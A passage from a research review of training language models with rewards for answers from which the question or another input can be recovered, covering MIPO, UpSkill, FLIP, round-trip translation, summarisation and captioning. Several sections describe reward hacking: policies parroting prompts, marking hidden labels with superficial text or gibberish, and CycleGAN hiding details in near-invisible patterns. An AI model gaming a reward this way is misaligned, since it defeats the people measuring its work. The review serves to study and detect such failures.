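| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.6% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 91.7% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

Accuracy rose for all five models with MIPO and fell for all five with imitation, so the comparison with other problems' answers helped. However, none of these pairs contrasts a right solution with a wrong one to the same problem. The smallest Llama's score on the GSM8K test rose from 22% to 29.5% with MIPO, although nearly four in five of its "preferred" solutions would have been wrong if the training problems were as hard as the test problems.

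The most likely explanation is that weak models often fail for reasons other than bad arithmetic. They may lose track of the numbers in the problem or put the final answer in the wrong format. Learning to tie a response more closely to its prompt could help with both. Nam and colleagues also found that the trained models spread their probability less widely over the multiple-choice options when they answered correctly. All of these changes could occur even if the pairs don't teach the model which solution is right.

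The gains are also modest for all but the smallest model, at 0.5 to 2.6 points. The GSM8K test used only 200 problems, so even the smallest Llama's rise there amounts to 15 more correct answers. MIPO beat reinforcement learning on verified answers for four of the five models, but that baseline was weak, since that training lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score from 84.5% to 69.8%.

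A more informative experiment would use rejected solutions to the same problem with one number changed. The two solutions would then share a topic and a style, and the policy would have to use the details of the problem to tell them apart.

PMI can also play a smaller part in training. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, use it on pairs of responses that already have preference labels. The labels decide which response is better, and the difference in PMI sets only the target margin between them, so a response with high PMI can still be rejected.

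### Revealing a hidden label

In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a label from 1 to 5, such as "Strategy 3", to each maths problem and rewarded a model for writing responses from which the label, rather than the question, could be recovered. They hoped that the labels would come to stand for different ways of solving a problem, so that five attempts, one for each label, would be more likely to include a correct one.

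Their reward adds up, over the words of a response,

log [p(word | problem, label, earlier words) / average of this probability over all five labels].

If there are five equally likely labels, a response can carry at most log 5 = 1.6 nats of information about which one the policy received. This formula can give a larger reward because it weights the labels equally at every word, even after earlier words have identified the label. Each further word that would be unlikely under the other labels can add up to another 1.6 nats. In one Qwen run, the average reward reached about 8 nats. The reward can therefore favour long stretches of distinctive text after the label is obvious.

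The policy distinguished some labels by superficial marks. In one Llama run, responses for label 3 typically began by repeating the problem, and those for label 1 were often chaotic. A Qwen model marked some labels by answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. Repeating the problem did no visible harm, since label 3 had the highest accuracy of the five labels, at 79%. Restatement served here to reveal the label, which a policy could also do with other marks, but when the question itself has to be recoverable, restating it is the most obvious choice.

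The label reward often rose suddenly. In runs of 2,000 steps, the policy usually learned to maximise it over a span of about 250 steps. In the two runs that Shah and colleagues examined closely, more than 60% of the improvement in problem-solving came during this jump, so a sudden rise in reward does not prove that a policy has begun to cheat. But a check made before the jump may be a poor guide to the policy afterwards.

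Other runs collapsed. The main experiments combined the label reward with a reward for correct answers and had no KL penalty. They comprised 12 runs, covering three models and four combinations of settings. Four runs ended with training accuracy below 20%, two of them at zero. Shah and colleagues say a common cause was the policy settling on a different kind of "gibberish" for each label. Some versions of the smallest model repeated a word or phrase endlessly. The team evaluated only five of the 12 runs on the test problems, leaving out those that had collapsed or had not learned the label reward, so the headline gains apply only to runs that trained successfully.

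They also trained the models on the label reward alone. Without a KL penalty, training often collapsed, so they used the last checkpoint before the collapse for Qwen (step 800) and Llama (step 200). The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single attempt and by at least one of five.

| Model | Attempts | Before training | Label reward alone | Label reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
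| Qwen 2.5, 7B | One | 53.4% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Five | 86.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | One | 77.0% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Five | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| R1-Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | One | 31.2% | 21.8% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Five | 70.4% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Shah and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing the smallest model's collapse. But the runs with the penalty also used learning rates 20 times lower for Qwen and 33 times lower for Llama, so slower training may explain part of the stability.

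A small arithmetic model was trained to build a correct calculation from three digits. In one group of runs, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 91% to 90%, 75% and 52% as the weight on the label reward rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A KL penalty was in place throughout, but it didn't stop the label reward from overriding correctness. Some of the loss is inherent in the task, since different labels have to produce different calculations and few calculations are correct.

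### Why DialoGPT parroted and FLIP's policy did not

DialoGPT learned to repeat the user's message when its developers rewarded it with the probability that a backward model assigned to that message given the reply. The newer training runs differ from DialoGPT's in several ways.

| Training run | What the score measured | What held the policy in place | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
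| DialoGPT | Probability of the exact message, from a trained backward model | Nothing reported | Not reported | Repeated the message |
| FLIP | Word overlap with one guess by a prompted 1.7B or 4B model | Low learning rate, no KL penalty | 400 steps at the echo count | Fewer copies, no clear change in paraphrase |
| MIPO | PMI under the starting model | Fixed responses and a reference model | Mostly one pass | Better answers, echoes not counted |
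| PPO on PMI | PMI under the current policy | KL weight of 0.001 | Mostly one pass | Mixed, with one severe fall |
| UpSkill without a KL penalty | Probability of a hidden label under the current policy | Nothing beyond a reward for correct answers in the main runs | Up to 2,000 steps | Gains in some runs, collapse in others |

A KL penalty can't explain why DialoGPT and FLIP had different results, because FLIP had none and DialoGPT's developers don't mention one. A more plausible explanation is how each run measured recoverability. DialoGPT's reward was based on the probability of the exact original message, which keeps rising as the response repeats more of its wording, and a copy repeats all of it. In FLIP, the model that guesses the instruction writes a single short one and is told not to follow the response's phrasing, so copying may raise the score much less.

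A stronger guesser could make echoing either less or more advantageous. It can infer the question from an ordinary answer, which reduces the advantage of echoing. But it can also use a subtle paraphrase of the question that a smaller model would miss. Wang and colleagues don't give separate echo counts for the two sizes of guesser, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

The starting policies differed too. DialoGPT had learned from Reddit threads, while OLMo 3 Think had already learned to answer requests and restated many of them in some form. If those restatements came with answers, the policy could receive any reward for restating without learning to stop answering.

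Length of training remains a serious alternative explanation. The jumps and collapses in UpSkill came at different points in different runs, and the absence of either in 400 steps with FLIP doesn't rule out a later change.

The most direct test would keep FLIP's policy, prompts and learning rate, but replace word overlap with the log-probability that the same Qwen3 model assigns to the real instruction. If the policy then began to copy the instruction, the change of measure would be the cause. Otherwise, the next things to vary would be the number of steps and the starting policy.

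### How to measure echoing during training

Researchers can't detect echoing from a rising reward, since DialoGPT's reward kept rising as the policy learned to repeat the prompt. They need to count verbatim and paraphrased restatements separately, using the same set of prompts at regular intervals. A program can find verbatim restatements by looking for long runs of words shared with the prompt. For paraphrases, a language model or a person has to mark the passages that restate the request, and people should check a sample of the model's decisions. For each count, researchers should also record whether the response goes on to answer the request.

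These counts measure how often the policy restates the question, but not how much reward it earns by doing so. Researchers can find that out by deleting the restated text and scoring the rest. Suppose the question is "Why do leaves turn red in autumn?" and three responses all begin "You want to know why leaves turn red in autumn." With that sentence, the guessing model reproduces the question exactly for all three, so each scores 1. The table shows what might happen when that sentence is deleted.

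| Rest of the response | New guess | F1 without the restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Some trees make red pigments as the days get shorter. | Why do some trees make red pigments in autumn? | 0.63 |
| Many people ask about that at this time of year. | What do many people ask about at this time of year? | 0.11 |
| Trees draw up red dye from the soil as it cools. | Why do trees turn red in autumn? | 0.86 |

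The empty response loses almost all its score, but the false response keeps more than the correct one. This test can therefore detect echoing but not errors, so researchers would still need a measure of correctness.

Repeating the calculation during training shows where the reward is coming from. Suppose the average score rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.60 at step 200 and 0.75 at step 400, while the score with restated text removed rises from 0.46 to 0.55 and then falls to 0.50. Nearly all the gain up to step 200 came from the rest of the responses. After that, the average score rose only because the policy restated the question, while the rest of the responses became less informative.

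Deleting any text may lower the score, so the test needs a control that removes an equally long passage from elsewhere in the response. The test is also hard to apply when the restatement and the answer share a sentence, as in "The capital of France is Paris". For such responses, the change over training is more informative than the score at any one checkpoint.

Training a second policy for as long on a different reward would show whether rewarding recoverability caused any change. The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare behaviour. If 300 responses contain no bare echoes, the true rate could still be about 1%, ten times the starting rate in the earlier four-way example.

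## Evidence from similar rewards in other tasks

Few groups have trained a language model by rewarding answers that reveal the question. Many more have trained models to produce text or images from which a second model could reconstruct another kind of input, such as a sentence to translate or a picture to describe. Their experiments show how closely reconstruction quality tracks output quality, and which shortcuts the models learned.

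### Translating there and back

One way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned this check into a reward. They trained one model to translate English into French and another to translate French into English. For an English sentence s and a French translation m, the reward was

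α log p(m) + (1 − α) log p(s|m).

The first term comes from a French language model and is higher for text that looks like ordinary French. The second is a recoverability reward, with the English sentence in place of the question. The English-to-French model learned to raise the total, and the French-to-English model learned to give the original sentence a higher probability after each translation. The procedure also ran in the opposite direction, starting from French sentences.

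Both models had already been trained on human translations, which the team gradually phased out during dual training. The table shows BLEU scores for the English-to-French model, first comparing its French with human translations, then comparing that French, translated back into English, with the original English.

| Human translations available | Training | Match with human translation | Match with original after return trip |
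|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Ordinary | 29.9 | 39.9 |
| 12 million | Dual | 32.1 | 51.8 |
| 1.2 million | Ordinary | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| 1.2 million | Dual | 28.7 | 48.9 |

The translations improved, but with the smaller data set, reconstruction improved by six times as many points as translation did. The dual model with 1.2 million human translations also reconstructed sentences far better than the ordinary model with 12 million but translated slightly worse, so ranking the two by reconstruction would have put them in the wrong order.

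Some of the improvement in reconstruction probably comes from more literal wording. Before dual training, the model translated "The majority of the growth" as "La plus grande partie de la croissance", which was translated back into English as "Most of the growth". Afterwards it wrote "La majorité de la croissance", which was translated back as "The majority of growth". Both French phrases are correct, but the second yields almost the original wording.

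For a translation model, echoing means leaving the sentence in English. The French language model should discourage this, but its weight, α, was only 0.005. If a copy scored 14 nats higher than a real translation on reconstruction, the French model would have to give the copy a log-probability about 2,800 nats lower to cancel the lead. That is 140 nats per word for a 20-word sentence, which is implausible. The vocabulary probably gave more protection, because the translation model could write only the 30,000 most common words on the French side of the data. Training also considered only the two most probable translations of each sentence, which would rarely have included a copy.

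Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used a single network for both directions, so its vocabulary did not rule out copying. They trained the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of No Language Left Behind, a model that covers 200 languages, using GRPO with a KL penalty. The model translated English sentences into one of six languages, including Wolof and Central Aymara, and then back into English. The reward was chrF++, which mainly counts the character sequences that the original and final English share.

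The translations moved closer to human ones in all six languages and at both model sizes. For the smaller model, the average chrF++ score against human translations rose from 33.5 to 36.5. More than half of that gain also appeared when Attia and Fikri trained the model in the ordinary way to reproduce the original sentence at the end of the round trip, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it. To check whether the model was writing nonsense that it could still translate back, they scored its output with separate language models. Under these models, the translations became more probable after training in five of the languages and slightly less probable in Bhojpuri. Attia and Fikri mention copying as a fault to watch for, but don't report how often it occurred.

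Training failed when BLEURT replaced chrF++ as the measure for comparing the two English sentences. BLEURT is a neural network that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. On Central Aymara, the BLEURT score rose while the translations' similarity to human ones collapsed. The round trip was the same, so the comparison method can determine whether training helps or ruins the model. This supports the idea that FLIP's policy avoided parroting partly because of how FLIP scored its guesses.

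Counting shared text, however, undervalues paraphrases. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares two Chinese translations of a sentence about how the West lost touch with its Greek roots as knowledge of Greek declined. When translated back, one gave nearly the original words and scored 82 on BLEU, while the other gave "understanding of the Greek language gradually fades" and scored 16. *DuPO* treats the low score as a sign of a poor translation, even though the back-translated sentence means almost the same as the original.

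Their round-trip training still raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter translation model on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 87.0 to 89.1 across 756 language pairs. Some of the gain may have come from the 7,000 human translations they also collected from the same source as the test sentences.

Models can also learn to write in the wrong language under translation rewards that don't use a round trip. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes models that were rewarded with a quality score for translating into Chinese and learned to produce non-Chinese text. A heavy penalty for any output that a language-detection program did not recognise as Chinese made this less common. The same kind of penalty would catch an English sentence copied into a "French" translation, but not an echoed question, which is already in the right language.

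### Summaries that fill in the blanks

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to summarise news articles without any human summaries. A program blanks out an article's keywords, and a second model tries to restore them with the help of the summary. The summariser gets a higher reward when the second model restores more keywords.

Suppose an article reports that an airline beat a union in court, and the program hides "airline", "union" and "court". The text "airline union court" would restore all three words, so this reward alone would encourage keyword stuffing. Laban and colleagues therefore added a fluency score from a language model and a limit on length. The policy still produced degenerate summaries, so they added penalties for repeating a phrase and for failing to finish a sentence.

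With all these parts, the method scored over two points higher on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, than earlier methods that used no example summaries. The passages it copied were also about half as long as those in earlier work. But none of the safeguards tests whether a summary is true. A false summary such as "The union beat the airline in court" is still fluent, short and complete, and it restores the same three words.

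### Captions and hidden copies

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) rewarded a captioning model for how well its captions identified their images, using scores from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The reward made captions more distinctive, but also ungrammatical and repetitive. The team reduced the problem by training CLIP's text component to recognise bad grammar, and human judges preferred the resulting captions to those from standard training.

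In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) scored each caption by generating an image from it and comparing that image with the original. They used the scores to build 866,000 pairs of better and worse outputs. A reward model trained on these pairs was better at judging detailed captions than existing measures, and training directly on the pairs improved both captioning and image generation. *SUDER* (2025) uses related rewards to train one model that both interprets and generates images, comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs for each input.

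Li and colleagues, who showed in theory that PMI measures topic and not correctness, also tested this on captions. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to score an image's own caption above captions of other images, which amounts to estimating PMI. The layer got 99% of its training comparisons right but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of human preferences. A layer trained on captions with one altered fact, such as a red fence changed to blue, did better than the untrained model.

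Even that layer could not separate a model's accurate captions from its inaccurate ones. When it was used to pick one of 16 captions for each image, about 40% of the picks mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 39% for random picks. The share fell to 32% when Li and colleagues trained the layer on the captioning models' own mistakes, using labels from a program that checked captions and answers. The improvement required information about which outputs were right, which the link between caption and image did not supply.

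Recoverable content can also be almost invisible to people, as Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. CycleGAN trains two networks to convert images from one kind to another and back, for example from aerial photographs to maps. Each map has to look like a real map, and the second network has to rebuild the photograph from it. The rebuilt photographs included details that seemed to be missing from the maps, such as a pattern of dots on a roof that the map showed as plain grey. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a faint pattern that the second network could read but people could hardly see.

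The requirement that maps look real has the same purpose as a fluency score for text. The network met it by hiding the copy in maps that still looked presentable. A reversible code like this can in theory receive the full reward, and the two networks could develop it because they learned together. Xia and colleagues' translators also learned together, so part of their gain in reconstruction may reflect patterns that only those two models shared. Having an unrelated model translate the French back into English would show how large that part is.

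### Messages that sway a listener

In *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, Wu (2021) trained two agents to play a guessing game. Both agents see the same two objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it in at most 15 words, and the listener chooses an object. One of the speaker's rewards was the mutual information between the message and the listener's choice, which measures how far the message shifts the listener's probabilities. A recoverability reward would instead link the message to what the speaker saw, but neither reward depends on whether the result is correct.

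If the listener starts out undecided, a message that makes it certain of the target and one that makes it certain of the wrong object both carry 1 bit. Training on mutual information alone gave the worst results in the study, below those of a speaker that had learned only from human descriptions. The best results came from combining mutual information with a reward for correct choices. Wu explains that a message can have high mutual information even when its influence is harmful, and that the task reward steers this influence in a useful direction. With both rewards, the speaker learned to describe an object's position, which human examples alone had not taught it.

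The game also shows that a listener trained alongside the speaker is a poor substitute for a person. The system asked people for example descriptions when the speaker's uncertainty passed a threshold, which Wu varied. With the fewest requests, the trained listener did best, choosing correctly 77% of the time, but people chose correctly only 70% of the time. With the most requests, people chose correctly 86% of the time. When the speaker had learned from no human descriptions, people chose correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

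### Predicting labels instead of questions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses predictability to label data without human help. The method predicts labels, such as whether a claim is true, rather than questions. The main part of its score is the sum of the log-probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. If the labels follow one idea that the model has learned, such as whether the arithmetic is correct, it can easily predict each one from the rest.

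Giving every claim the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same question true. Suppose the data contain two arithmetic problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, the log-probabilities add up to −0.9. If it labels all four answers true, with a probability of 0.98 each, they add up to −0.1. But each problem then has a contradiction, and a penalty of 1 for each lowers the total to −2.1, below the −0.9 for the correct labels.

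That rule still allows all four answers to be called false, which is just as predictable and contradicts nothing. In practice the labels were good, perhaps because the search starts from a few random labels and adds the others one at a time. Models trained on them did as well as models trained on correct labels on a maths test and a test of common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also used the method to build a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

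The method relies on what the model has already learned about truth or quality. It failed when the preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. Guessing a question from an answer doesn't require knowledge of truth or quality.

### From preserving the input to answering a question

A good translation preserves what the source says, so many errors make the source harder to recover. If a translator changes "1908" to "1918", the wrong year will appear when someone translates the sentence back. But a good answer has to add something that the question lacks. If a user asks when Australia chose the site of its capital, the user needs the year, and reconstructing the question doesn't test whether the year is right.

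The remedies for copying don't transfer easily either. A language check can catch an untranslated sentence, and a fluency score can catch a string of keywords. An echoed question is fluent and grammatical, so catching it requires checking whether the response answers the question.

She and colleagues adapted reconstruction to maths problems by hiding only part of the question. In one example, a box contains 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, and the question asks for the total. The answer, 8, fits many other questions, so nobody could rebuild this one from it. Instead, the model has to work out the number of blue balls from the 3 red ones and the proposed total. A total of 8 gives 5, which matches the hidden number and earns the reward, while a total of 9 gives 6 and earns nothing. This version can detect an arithmetic slip that guessing the whole question would miss.

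It also removes the benefit of echoing. The model already has the rest of the question and receives only the final answer, not the full solution. If it could read a solution that began "There are 3 red balls and 5 blue ones", it could copy the 5.

She and colleagues kept a hidden number only if exactly one of the answers they had sampled led back to it. Training on this reward raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on four maths competitions from 67.9% to 74.4%, and three other models gained 5.4 to 7.3 points. Without this filter on hidden numbers, average accuracy on three of the competitions was 5.4 points lower for the Qwen3 model and 3.6 points lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a separate run, a model trained this way performed about as well as one rewarded for matching known answers.

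The check can fail if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. Suppose it multiplies base by height without halving when it calculates the area of a triangle with a base of 4 and a height of 6, and answers 24. Asked which height gives an area of 24 with a base of 4, it makes the same mistake and answers 6, so the wrong area earns the reward. The correct area, 12, would earn no reward, because the model would then answer 3 for the height. She and colleagues use one model for both steps, which makes such shared mistakes more likely, but the gains in accuracy suggest that they were not common enough to spoil the training.

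The method also needs a question with a part that can be recovered only from the right answer. She and colleagues say that open-ended tasks such as creative writing remain difficult. Explanations are difficult for a similar reason. Hiding one word of the Moon question might leave "Why does the ___ always show the same face to the Earth?" A reader can fill that gap without seeing any answer, so a correct explanation and a false one would earn the same reward.
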